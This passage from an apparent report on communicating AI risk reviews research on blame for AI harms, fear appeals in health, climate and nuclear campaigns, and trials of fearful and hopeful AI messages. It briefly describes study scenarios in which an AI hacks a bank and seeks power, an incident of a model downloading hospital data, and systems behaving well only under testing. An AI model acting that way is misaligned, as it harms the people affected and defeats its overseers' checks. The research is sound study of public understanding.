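These readers' view of AI's impact on society worsened by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, with a Bayes factor of 37.

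The paper tests only the change within this group, with no control group. The fall in confidence is unlikely to be explained by the questions about safety testing, although they were different before and after reading and that difference could have produced a drop by itself. Readers of the other four packets answered the same two sets of questions, and their confidence in testing rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points.

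The evidence favoured no change in how readers of the packet ranked the responsibility of users and developers for everyday harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. It was inconclusive on whether their views about loss of control changed. Readers also used somewhat more anthropomorphic language in their own writing after reading the packet. The paper describes the evidence for this as strong, but the reported factor of 2.7 is below the paper's own threshold for strong evidence.

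The loss of confidence in testing should worry anyone who wants to use a frightening text to win support for mandatory safety tests, because the text may leave readers more alarmed about AI but less convinced that the tests work. The experiment cannot show which part of the packet reduced confidence, because the packet differed from the others in nearly everything, including its subject. Studies that directly compare fearful and hopeful texts are better suited to that question.

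### Changing what happened

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied the story itself. British and American participants read that a widely used AI system had hacked hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much the AI and Brown had each caused the losses and how much blame each deserved.

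In the main experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions. These match the three levels of autonomy used above to judge whether a description is accurate. In the low-autonomy version, Brown told the AI to make money by breaking into the bank. In the medium version, he asked it to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose to hack. In the high version, he only mentioned his political ambitions, and the AI developed a drive for power, decided that money would help, and robbed the bank.

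| Who chose the goal and the means | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose both (low autonomy) | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI the means (medium) | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both (high) | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Between the low and medium versions, blame on the user fell by more than a standard deviation (*d* = 1.36) and blame on the AI rose by *d* = 0.86, both large shifts. The effect of Joo's guitar-playing Tony was smaller (*d* = 0.35).

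The low-autonomy version is especially informative because its active verbs present the AI as the culprit. The AI "identified security flaws", "bypassed protections" and transferred the money. Readers still put most of the blame on Brown because they knew he had ordered the crime. The text also called him "malicious", which probably increased the blame.

However, readers gave almost the same ratings to the medium version, in which an AI picks a criminal way to do an innocent errand, and the high version, in which an AI seeks power for itself. Specialists consider these very different dangers. A communicator who wants the public to see the difference will have to explain it rather than rely on the story.

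Another experiment reversed the roles. When the AI ordered Brown to rob the bank and he did it, readers rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 57. Readers seem to expect a person to be able to refuse. When Brown gave the order and the AI carried it out, they again rated his blame at 87. Carro and Lagnado attribute the pattern to perceived autonomy, arguing that people treat an AI that follows instructions as a mechanism that passes on someone else's intention.

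### What happens when the developer enters the story

Another version by Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI. In the medium-autonomy story, the developer had failed to carry out proper security evaluations, which experts said could have anticipated the failure. Readers gave the developer a blame rating of 82, higher than the AI (68) or the user (36).

Readers gave the user a blame score of 50 in the earlier experiment, which had no developer. The user's score was about 13 points lower with a developer in the story, even though the new text also had Brown go grocery shopping while the AI ran unsupervised. The AI's score fell by only about 5 points, from 74 to 68, a difference that could be due to chance. When the user had ordered the crime, adding a developer made no significant difference to how much readers blamed him.

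The comparison has two weaknesses. It is between two experiments with different participants, so people were not randomly assigned to read about the developer. The developer was also negligent in the story, and merely naming it might have a much smaller effect. Still, the comparison offers some evidence that most ordinary readers can see an AI as the actor and also hold its makers responsible, as long as the story includes what the makers did wrong.

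A detailed account of how an AI system's components interacted could lead readers to blame the people involved less, even if the account is accurate. When Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and an "agentic tool" that carried it out, the user's blame in the medium-autonomy story fell to 28, even though the story included no other new person. This again compares separate experiments, so it only suggests such an effect.

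### Why the results differ

The results of the wording experiments and the bank experiments are compatible because the studies differed in what they changed and what they asked readers to judge. Carro and Lagnado changed the facts of an incident and asked who was to blame for it. Petersen and Almor also asked about the incident in the text, but kept the facts nearly constant and found an effect too small to appear in the averages. Hou and colleagues changed the wording of general explanations, then asked about AI in general or about harms the texts had not mentioned. Reading that companies "use" recommendation systems is unlikely to make someone blame a developer for a chatbot's mistake about opening hours.

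The evidence so far suggests that changing the events a text describes affects whom readers blame more than changing its verbs does. None of these experiments varied both in the same story, which would be the proper test. They also used paid participants who had to read a full page of facts carefully, while someone who glances at a headline on a phone has less information.

Grammar probably matters most when it removes a fact. "The candle toppled" leaves out Mrs. Smith, who toppled it. The rival headlines about the Medicare portal differed in the events they reported as well as in their verbs. A writer who reports both the hack and the late notice can probably use an active verb for the AI without misleading readers.

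### Telling people that AI finds patterns

Communicators can also change what readers think AI is before telling them about any incident. The fullest advice on this is in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues. It recommends defining AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data", then adding that AI isn't aware or conscious as humans are, and explaining that people choose the data, design and test the programs, and interpret the results.

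The guide came out in March 2026, but the research behind it is older. According to its methods supplement, published in May 2026, the Institute surveyed 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, held six focus groups with 36 people in August 2023, and interviewed 50 people in December 2022 and another 50 in August 2024. It also ran a pilot survey of 250 people to choose the definition. The surveys of American adults ended in March 2023, the same month as the open letter calling for a pause in AI training.

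By the Institute's measure, people in the pilot understood AI better after reading any of five similar definitions, and 21% reported that their understanding had changed. In the focus groups and interviews, some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over human societies. They were "seemingly reassured" by the statement that AI has no consciousness, and went on to talk about AI as a technology that humans can control.

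So the reassurance came mainly from the sentence about consciousness, and the evidence for it is qualitative. Respondents in the pilot and the first two survey waves were asked whether AI can think, feel, become conscious or work without people, but not whether it might take over. The definition plausibly calms people, but these figures don't show how many or for how long.

The FrameWorks Institute found that people tend to see AI as opposed to humanity and as far more independent of human choices than it is. This makes it hard for them to notice who selected the data or who profits from the system. The Institute wants existential fears "pushed to the background" so that people can concentrate on what they can influence. It focuses on social harms, such as software that sends police patrols to already over-policed Black neighbourhoods because it learned from past arrests. The Institute admits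 that its definition of AI leaves out technical detail and might lead people to believe that AI is objective and error-free, so it advises adding that human data can be biased.

The definition suits the patrol software well. The program finds patterns in arrest records, and a police department decides what to do with them. Someone who pictures a thinking machine will overlook the department's role. The advice also gives people a sense that they can change something, which is necessary if a warning is meant to prompt action.

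The guide does not discuss AI agents, and its description of AI does not justify reassurance about the agents of 2026. The OpenAI model that downloaded the hospital data may well have been finding patterns in large amounts of data, in some sense, but no reader would have predicted a break-in from that description. Like Wiener's bottle factory, the model did not need to be conscious to cause harm. The focus group participants who concluded that AI can't take over because it isn't conscious made an understandable mistake, which communicators shouldn't encourage.

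Stressing human involvement creates a similar problem, because people can be involved without being in control. People were involved throughout the Medicare incident, and it still happened. Carro and Lagnado end their paper with a related warning that people may think they control technologies that are in practice beyond their influence.

A definition for 2026 could keep the Institute's emphasis on people without the false comfort:

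AI systems are computer programs that companies train on huge amounts of data. Some can now carry out long tasks by themselves, sometimes in ways nobody chose or expected. They don't have to be conscious to cause harm, and the companies that build them decide what they can access.

Nobody has tested this wording. It would probably calm people less than the Institute's version, and a trial would have to establish whether it would leave them feeling able to act.

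### Rules for writers

The evidence is uneven, so the rules below are best bets, and the earlier ones have more support than the later ones.

- Name the developer, and describe what it did or failed to do. "The chatbot gave a customer dangerous allergy advice" becomes "The restaurant put a chatbot on its website without checking its answers about allergies, and it gave a customer dangerous advice." If the software company had skipped its own tests, that belongs in the sentence too. The name alone may achieve little.
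- Make clear who chose the goal and who chose the means. Readers in the bank experiments responded strongly to this information, and they can't work it out from a phrase like "an AI-related breach".
- Use a plain active verb for the AI when the AI did the thing. "The agent opened the files" is accurate, and there is little sign that it protects the company if the company's part is in the story as well. Sentences bent out of shape to avoid it ("the agent was used to open the files") can even mislead, because they suggest that somebody wanted the files opened.
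- Leave out human names, hobbies and feelings. They raise blame on the AI, which cannot pay damages or change its policy, and they tell readers nothing about the danger.
- Keep the people in view when explaining the technology. If a piece needs three paragraphs on how a planning model passes instructions to other software, it should return to the user and the developer afterwards.
- Do not use the absence of consciousness as evidence of safety. It is fair to correct someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings, but what the system can do and who can stop it are separate matters.
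- When trying out a draft on readers, ask them to rate each party's responsibility separately. A question that makes them divide 100% will show blame moving from the company to the AI even if they would happily blame both.

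## What health, climate and nuclear campaigns show about fear and collective action

Hou and colleagues could not tell which part of their Doomsday packet lowered readers' confidence in safety testing. For more than seventy years, health researchers have studied the closely related question of when a frightening message gets people to protect themselves and when it puts them off. Institutions still disagree about fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work.

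The worry that frightening messages can backfire goes back at least to 1953, when the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described how people defend themselves against a message that makes them anxious. As *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises their work, people may stop paying attention, become hostile to the person delivering the warning, or forget the warning and play down the danger.

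### Witte's model, applied to a tetanus poster

In 1992 the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which is meant to predict who will act on a warning and who will react defensively to it. Suppose a farm shop puts up a poster warning that a dirty cut can let in tetanus bacteria, whose toxin locks the muscles and can kill.

A farmer who reads a poster about tetanus first judges the threat, meaning how bad the disease is and how likely she is to get it. If she had a booster last year, she feels little threat, and the rest of the poster will make little difference to her.

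If the threat seems real, she becomes afraid and judges whether she can do anything about it. She asks whether the vaccine works (response efficacy) and whether she can get it (self-efficacy). If the answer to both is yes, she focuses on the danger and books an injection. Witte called this danger control.

Now suppose the local clinic has closed, or she doesn't believe in vaccines. She is just as frightened but sees no way to reduce the danger, so she tries to reduce her fear instead, which is called fear control. She may decide that the poster is exaggerated or that a drug company paid for it, or she may stop looking at it. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a 2026 paper on college students, uses the same distinction for the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine, and lists avoidance, minimising and rejecting the message among the signs of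 fear control.

The model predicts that a more gruesome photograph on the poster will push a farmer with a clinic nearby towards getting an injection, and a farmer without one towards denial. The remedy is to add efficacy information. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) quotes a message from a Spanish team's experiment that called vaccination "the single most efficacious measure" against tetanus, which should raise response efficacy. A line such as "the nurse on Mill Road gives it free on Tuesdays" should raise self-efficacy.

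In this example, vaccination depends only on one farmer and one nurse, so the model doesn't include collective efficacy as a separate factor.

### Whether fear backfires

In the meta-analysis *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) pooled the results of 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who got a frightening message with people who got less frightening material.

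The frightening messages moved people in the recommended direction by *d* = 0.29 on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This means that about 61% of the people who saw one scored higher than the average person who didn't. Messages that included an efficacy statement had a larger effect (*d* = 0.43) than messages without one (*d* = 0.21).

Tannenbaum and colleagues used these figures to test two versions of Witte's idea. The strong version predicts that a frightening message without an efficacy statement will do harm, the weak version only that it will do less good. The evidence fit the weak version, and the team reported finding no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

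A message without an efficacy statement can still reach people who feel able to act. Most people already know how to fasten a seat belt, for example, so a film of a car crash does not have to tell them. Witte's prediction about denial applies to people who are frightened and feel helpless. The 154 samples without an efficacy statement must have included many people who did not feel helpless, so they are a limited test of that prediction.

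A few of the studies in the meta-analysis did try to create low efficacy, and their results vary widely. In a smoking experiment by Wong and Cappella, frightening messages had no effect at low efficacy (*d* = −0.01) and a large one at high efficacy (*d* = 0.81), with nearly 280 people in each comparison. In a study of bulimia by Smalec and Klingle, fear appears to have backfired at low efficacy (*d* = −0.60) and had a large effect at high efficacy (*d* = 1.40), but each figure comes from only 22 people. In other small studies, fear worked well even without high efficacy.

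Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared highly frightening messages with moderately frightening ones, using only studies with at least three levels of fear. The extra fear made no detectable difference (*d* = −0.05), though the estimate comes from 21 samples and its confidence interval (−0.34 to 0.24) includes both a modest loss and a modest gain. Still, a writer who has already described a serious danger has no good reason to expect a more frightening description to work better.

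Critics of fear appeals think that reviews like this one include too many studies that cannot answer the question. One of them explains in Sciencer (2016) that earlier reviews were not strict enough about this. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour rather than thoughts or intentions.

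In those six studies, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31). Peters and colleagues therefore advise using threatening messages only when pilot studies have shown that the campaign raises efficacy. They also found, though this result gets less attention, that raising efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71). If that is right, a purely reassuring message is also weak, because people who see no danger have no reason to adopt a remedy.

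One review draws on a large body of loosely relevant evidence, the other on six studies that fit the question exactly. Six studies are too few to settle much, but they measured behaviour and tested the combination of threat and efficacy on which the model depends. The disagreement is also smaller than its tone suggests, since Peters and colleagues found that threat without efficacy had no effect, not that it did harm. After further debate in 2018, both sides agreed that frightening messages have at most small effects on people with low efficacy, unless something else raises their efficacy.

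### Which kind of efficacy helps

Most theories assume that a frightening message must tell people both that the remedy works and that they can carry it out. Earlier reviews had combined these two kinds of efficacy information, so Bigsby and Albarracín coded them separately in 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, with intentions and behaviour as the outcomes. Fear appeals worked better when they included evidence that the remedy works, but telling people that they could carry it out, or showing them how, made no difference.

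Even messages that cast doubt on the remedy did not significantly weaken the effect of fear, another result the strong version of Witte's idea would not predict.

Self-efficacy information may have had no effect because a sentence like "you can easily do this" is easy to write, and readers give it little weight. Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) reports that Dolores Albarracín, who worked on both meta-analyses, advised against relying on fear alone and recommended training people in the skills they need. The later result doesn't contradict her advice, because training takes longer than reading a leaflet.

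The result is mildly encouraging for communication about AI, because a writer can give evidence that a proposed law would work, even though it would be hard to persuade readers that they can personally fix a frontier model. However, these studies are overwhelmingly about health, and almost all the remedies were things that one person could do.

Very few studies of fear measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review, covers 54 articles and reports generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, by Sato and Takasaki, people saw a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and uptake was the same in both groups.

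### What gloom did in 63 countries

Climate researchers have run much larger trials, and climate change is more like AI in that no reader can solve it alone. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven short interventions on almost 60,000 people in 63 countries. One gave people a gloomy account of the effects of climate change to arouse negative emotions. Another asked them to describe what they were doing to keep the planet habitable in a letter to a child who would read it as an adult.

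The best intervention depended on the outcome. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) recall in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* that the letter increased policy support the most, while the gloomy text increased sharing of climate information on social media the most, by about 12%. The trial also measured effortful behaviour by having participants work through a tedious number task to get real trees planted. No intervention increased this effort, and several reduced it.

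In this trial, gloomy messages increased people's stated willingness to share but did not get more trees planted. The hopeful and neutral interventions didn't either, so the failure can't be due to gloom in particular. Participants may have been tired of the survey after several minutes of reading and writing. People often cite the trial as proof that doom produces clicks and not action, but it supports only the part about clicks.

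Vlasceanu's own advice covers both the danger and the efficacy of acting together. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) quotes Vlasceanu as recommending three topics for people who are still uncertain about climate change: local consequences such as wildfires and floods, the effects on people's children within decades, and the "usefulness and efficacy of engaging in collective action".

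### The collective-efficacy trial

Vlasceanu and a large team led by Danielle Goldwert then tested the last of those topics directly. They randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 exercises lasting about five minutes, or to a control group that watched a video about tying knots. Afterwards, everyone could choose to act on climate change.

The team combined the responses into scores from 0 to 100. Public awareness advocacy covered signing up for newsletters, sharing a video, and committing to talk about the climate and to march. Political advocacy covered signing a petition, writing to a representative, and committing to support climate-friendly politicians. The control group scored 32 on public awareness advocacy and 42 on political advocacy. The table gives the gains over the control group for four of the exercises.

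| What people saw or read | Public awareness | Political |
|---|---|---|
| Past successes of climate campaigns, and the happiness and friendships that taking part can bring | +10 | +6 |
| Frightening effects on children, the elderly and the poor, followed by the claim that collective action can prevent them | +6 | +4 |
| A talk on how the oil company BP popularised the "carbon footprint", and why organising achieves more than changing light bulbs | +4 | +3 |
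| Americans' shared responsibility for past emissions | +2 (could be chance) | 0 |

The collective-efficacy exercise in the top row had the largest effect on both scores, although it was not clearly ahead of an appeal to keep America's nature pure and sacred. People were told that the Sunrise Movement had helped get climate policies into the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022, and then wrote about their own experiences of collective action. The team's follow-up studies suggest that belief in efficacy accounted for most of the effect and that the promise of good feelings added to it.

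The exercise that paired fear with a remedy had roughly two-thirds the effect of the other exercise, and it clearly did not backfire. The two exercises differed in much more than emotional tone, so the gap between them is not a clean measure of how much fear reduces effectiveness.

The talk in the third row is relevant to the choice between portraying AI as a tool or as an agent, because it named a company and described what the company had done to shift attention away from itself. This talk helped, but less than a story about winning. An appeal to guilt, which put the reader among the culprits, did not help.

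The headline figures may be somewhat too high. In the collective-efficacy group, 73% of people finished the outcome questions, compared with 61% of the control group. The team also ran an analysis that adjusted for party, age, income and other traits, but it included only people who had finished the survey. In that analysis, the gains from collective efficacy were 7 points for public awareness and 3 for political advocacy. The gains from fear with a remedy were 4 points and 1 point, and the 1-point gain could be due to chance. A separate correction for dropout changed the main results little.

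The exercises ranked differently on writing letters to representatives, one of the most demanding actions in the trial. The team delivered these letters. The exercise that presented protecting the environment as patriotic did best. The hopeful exercise, on collective efficacy, and the frightening one, which paired fear with a remedy, did about equally well. Collective efficacy raised the share of people who wrote in favour of climate action from about 34% to 38%, and fear with a remedy raised it to about 37%.

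Results also varied by political identity. Most of the exercises had little effect on Republicans, whose largest gain was in donations and other financial advocacy, in response to the appeal to purity.

Nobody knows how long these effects last. A follow-up two weeks later detected no difference between the control group and any other group. Only a quarter of participants responded, so it could easily have missed an effect, but it gives no evidence that one persisted.

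Another concern is that these findings may not replicate. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, repeated tests of three famous climate messages with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that the messages were persuasive. They then tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans, and six had significant effects. Unlike most messages, the collective-efficacy exercise has done well in one large trial, but another team should repeat that trial before campaigners rely on the exercise.

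Political scientists have long agreed that people join campaigns when they think joining works. Anspach and Draguljić (2025) point out in *Efficacy and Action* that this does not explain which messages make people think so. One of the few tested answers is to describe a group of ordinary people who achieved something, as the Sunrise example does.

### Fatalism about the climate

In *Unstoppable Climate Change?*, Adam Mayer and Keith Smith (2019) used surveys from many countries to study the opposite belief, that climate change is beyond human control. They found that people who held this belief were less likely to have changed their behaviour because of climate change and less willing to pay to reduce it.

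This fits the model's account of fear control, but surveys of this kind can't show whether fatalism or inaction came first. Someone who doesn't want to pay a carbon tax has a motive to decide that it's too late to stop climate change. Even if fatalism does discourage action, that doesn't show that gloomy messages cause fatalism.

Messages without gloom may also make people feel powerless. Goldwert and colleagues cite research in which presenting climate solutions as individual actions made people feel helpless and worry that others would not do their share. A cheerful list of ten things to do at home can make the problem look hopeless because readers can see how little those actions would achieve.

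### *The Day After* and the nuclear freeze

The best-known attempt to frighten a whole country about a technology is *The Day After*, a television film shown by the American network ABC on 20 November 1983. In the film, a nuclear attack destroys Kansas City and leaves the people of nearby Lawrence, Kansas, dying of radiation sickness. About 100 million people watched. The closing text said that a real attack would probably be worse, and that the film-makers hoped the film would inspire nations and their leaders to find the means to prevent one, but it did not mention any particular means. In Witte's terms, the film had a great deal of threat and almost no efficacy.

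William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans by telephone just before and just after the broadcast of *The Day After*. They reported in *Before and After The Day After* (1986) that opinions about nuclear policy had hardly moved, a result the subtitle calls "unexpected".

A before-and-after poll can miss some of a film's effects. Newspapers had discussed the film for weeks, so some people may have changed their minds before the first interview. Many viewers already thought that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, so their views could hardly grow stronger. Opinions about weapons policy also differ from fear and from what people do in the following months. The poll is decent evidence that the film didn't change the public's views overnight. It can't show whether the film pushed some people into activism and others into denial, since those changes could cancel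 out in an average.

Claims about the film's effect on policy usually centre on Ronald Reagan, who saw it at Camp David in October and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. The diary doesn't show how much, if at all, the film contributed to the treaty. In the same entry, Reagan concluded that America must have a deterrent as well as prevent a war, and new American missiles began to arrive in West Germany within days of the broadcast. By 1987 the Soviet Union also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted an agreement.

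*The Day After* also didn't create the mass movement of the time, which began before the film aired. The nuclear freeze campaign grew out of a 1980 proposal by Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and that November voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that had one on the ballot. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one in October, three weeks before the film aired.

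Unlike the film, the freeze campaign asked for one thing that could be stated in a sentence, and it gave people something to do about it where they lived, such as voting at a town meeting. This is a plausible explanation for the campaign's growth, but nobody ran an experiment to test it. Even so, the two governments never adopted the freeze, and in 1984 Reagan, who opposed it, carried 49 states. Large majorities had told pollsters that they supported a freeze, but many of those people must have voted on issues that were more salient to them.

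### What one person can do

Smoking is a favourable case for fear appeals because a smoker who reads a frightening label can lower their own risk by quitting. But Malouff (2018) notes in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?* that critics of fear appeals rest much of their case on smokers' low confidence that they can quit. If fear appeals work poorly on people who doubt their own willpower, they are likely to work even less well on people who correctly believe they can't remove a danger alone.

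| Danger | What one person can achieve alone | Who has to change for the danger to shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Most of the protection they need, by quitting | The smoker, though taxes and smoking bans help |
| Climate change | A real but tiny reduction in emissions | Governments, energy companies and very large numbers of consumers |
| Nuclear war | Almost nothing that makes war less likely | The governments that own the weapons |
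| Loss of control over advanced AI | Almost nothing that makes the systems safer | A small number of developers, and the governments that can regulate them |

Loss of control, the AI danger in the bottom row, is closest to nuclear war, because one person giving up chatbots does not make the next model safer. Some present harms of AI are closer to smoking, since a parent can protect a child immediately by taking a companion chatbot off the child's phone. A public message can therefore honestly offer an individual remedy for those harms, but not for loss of control.

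Collective efficacy therefore matters most for the larger danger. To have it, a reader needs to believe that the remedy would work, that the group can achieve it, and that their own part makes a difference. Someone can believe the first two and still not take part because they think the campaign will succeed or fail without them. The climate exercise addressed this partly by promising that taking part feels good, which is true whether or not one more person changes the outcome.

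Honest evidence of response efficacy, meaning evidence that a proposed action works, is harder to provide for AI than for climate change or nuclear weapons. It is also the one kind of efficacy information that helped in Bigsby and Albarracín's review. A climate campaigner can say with confidence that burning less coal reduces emissions. In 1983 people argued about whether disarming would make war more likely, but they generally accepted that fewer missiles meant fewer explosions. With AI, specialists disagree about whether safety tests can catch a system that behaves well only during testing.

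The threat from AI also needs more explaining than nuclear war or climate change. Everyone who watched *The Day After* had heard of Hiroshima, but many people have never heard a specific account of how an AI system could get out of its developers' control. On Witte's model, they will not look for a remedy until they believe there is a threat. A campaign that copied only the hopeful half of the climate exercise would not give them a reason to believe that. Goldwert and colleagues' participants lived in a country where the danger was already familiar, and even in the control group 65% were prepared to commit to a climate march.

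Collective action may be easier on AI than on climate change in one respect. Only a handful of companies can train the most advanced models, whereas stopping climate change means altering how billions of people heat their homes and travel. A campaign can name those companies, and a legislature can regulate most of them. Communicators can truthfully use this as an argument for collective efficacy, though no health or climate trial can show how readers will respond to it.

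## Tests of fearful and hopeful messages about AI, and how to run one

Few studies have compared the effects of frightening and hopeful texts about AI on randomly assigned readers. Other studies are often cited as if they had, but they compared something else or nothing at all. The closest match to a communicator's choice between fear and hope is a master's dissertation from the University of Oxford.

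### The Oxford experiment

Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful article highlighted promising work on reducing them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

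The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 2% of the control group gave existential risk from AI the highest rating, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. The share who gave it the lowest rating was a third as large among those readers as in the control group. The effect might have been larger if readers had not found the fearful article less credible than the others.

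The fearful article also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People who felt more afraid after reading were more likely to support a pause, and those who felt more hopeful were less likely. Older people and women supported it more.

The results for regulation were different. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support compared with the control group. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences among the three articles could have been due to chance.

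Readers of the hopeful article thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible, but it doesn't seem to have worked by making them feel hopeful. People who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation, whichever article they had read. These results resemble the health research, in which fear worked better alongside evidence that the remedy works.

Readers of either the fearful or the hopeful articles were more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. These effects were fairly small. Feeling either emotion strongly seemed to strengthen these intentions.

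Roniger's experiment offers some support for the view that fear works better in a campaign for a pause and that writing about remedies works better in a campaign for a regulator. But the evidence that readers' feelings explain these results is weaker than the comparisons between articles, because Roniger randomly assigned only the articles. Someone who already worried about AI would probably report more fear after reading any of the articles and would also be keener on regulation.

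Roniger acknowledged the study's other weaknesses. It was a first study of this kind, done in one summer, and it tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Roniger also had trouble choosing the statistical analyses and asked readers to interpret the results with some caution. Testing many things raises the chance of a false alarm. If the effects don't exist, a single test at the 5% level has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm, and ten independent tests have about a 40% chance of at least one.

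The study also used only one article for each emotional tone. The hopeful article may have been better written or contained more persuasive facts, and no analysis of these data can fully separate the effects of those differences from the effect of its hopefulness. When a commenter raised this, Roniger agreed that the articles differed in other ways and said this was why the survey asked people which emotions they had felt.

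### Good news about AI is a different kind of hope

A larger American experiment, funded by Georgia State University, is easy to mistake for a test of fear against hope. In May 2024, about 3,000 people read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group of 1,330 read nothing more. Another 829 then read a mock news article called "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", and 877 read a negative article of about the same length. Both articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. In the positive article, for example, AI gave students personal tutoring, while in the negative one students stopped learning to write.

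The table gives each article's effect compared with the control group, in points on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Positive article | Negative article |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting AI to improve jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Thinking that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no significant effect | +0.21 |
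| Trust that science solves problems | no significant effect | −0.22 |
| Wanting scientists to understand the problems before releasing more AI | no significant effect | +0.31 |

The bad news changed opinion more than the good news did, and it also lowered people's trust in science in general. A campaign that wants scientists to test AI systems has reason to worry about that loss of trust. The Doomsday text raises a similar concern because it lowered readers' confidence in safety testing.

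Full articles also shifted opinion more than single sentences did. The earlier experiment by Bingaman's team, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, used only a sentence about "social progress" or "Pandora's box". Support for developing AI was 58% with no such sentence, 59% with the positive one and 55% with the negative one.

The positive article in the 2024 experiment was hopeful about AI, while Roniger's was hopeful about controlling it. Someone can agree with everything in "Better Lives for Us All" and see no need for a safety law. The experiment shows that praise and criticism of AI change opinions in opposite directions, but it doesn't show whether a warning should include a remedy.

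The comparison with the control group may also be biased. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. Hurried or uninterested people were therefore more likely to remain in the control group than in the groups that read one, and their opinions may differ from those of careful readers.

### What vivid stories add

Another way to make a warning stronger is to tell a story about one person. In a student-led project, researchers used ChatGPT to draft several short stories about AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons, and edited them for consistency. Each story had one version that followed a single victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. The researchers measured the concern of 1,794 people in the United States,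 Britain and Australia before and after each person read one story.

Every story raised concern, but the stories about individuals raised it more, and readers found them more vivid. The type of victim made no detectable difference to concern once the researchers accounted for vividness and how much control readers thought they had.

The comparison between the two versions is sound evidence that a story about a single victim raises concern more than statistics do, at least for the first few minutes. Vividness is less clearly the reason, since people who were more concerned may have rated the same story as more vivid. Most of the stories were about harms that have already had victims, but the most compelling was a hypothetical one about a victim of a nerve agent designed with AI. This suggests that a writer can make a future danger vivid too.

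But greater concern does not always lead to support for a policy. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own lives with the help of an AI system. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about cuts to science funding that delayed the writer's medical appointment by 14 months. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted daily life. Writing made the danger feel closer than reading an expert's story on the same subject did, by almost the same amount in both experiments (*d* = 0.36 and 0.38). Its effect on policy attitudes, though, was 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites, so a communicator who measured only closeness would have thought the two exercises equally successful.

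The gap can be wider when a study measures action. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a climate experiment in which American parents read AI-written letters in the voice of their future child or another future person. The letters aroused empathic concern but did not increase engagement with climate action. The researchers suspect that showing good and bad futures in the same letter may have made the good one seem less achievable. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but if it is right, writers should be careful with messages like Roniger's mixed article.

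### Tests without a comparison group

In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a public talk about the book at Harvard University. He spoke for about 13 minutes, talked for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

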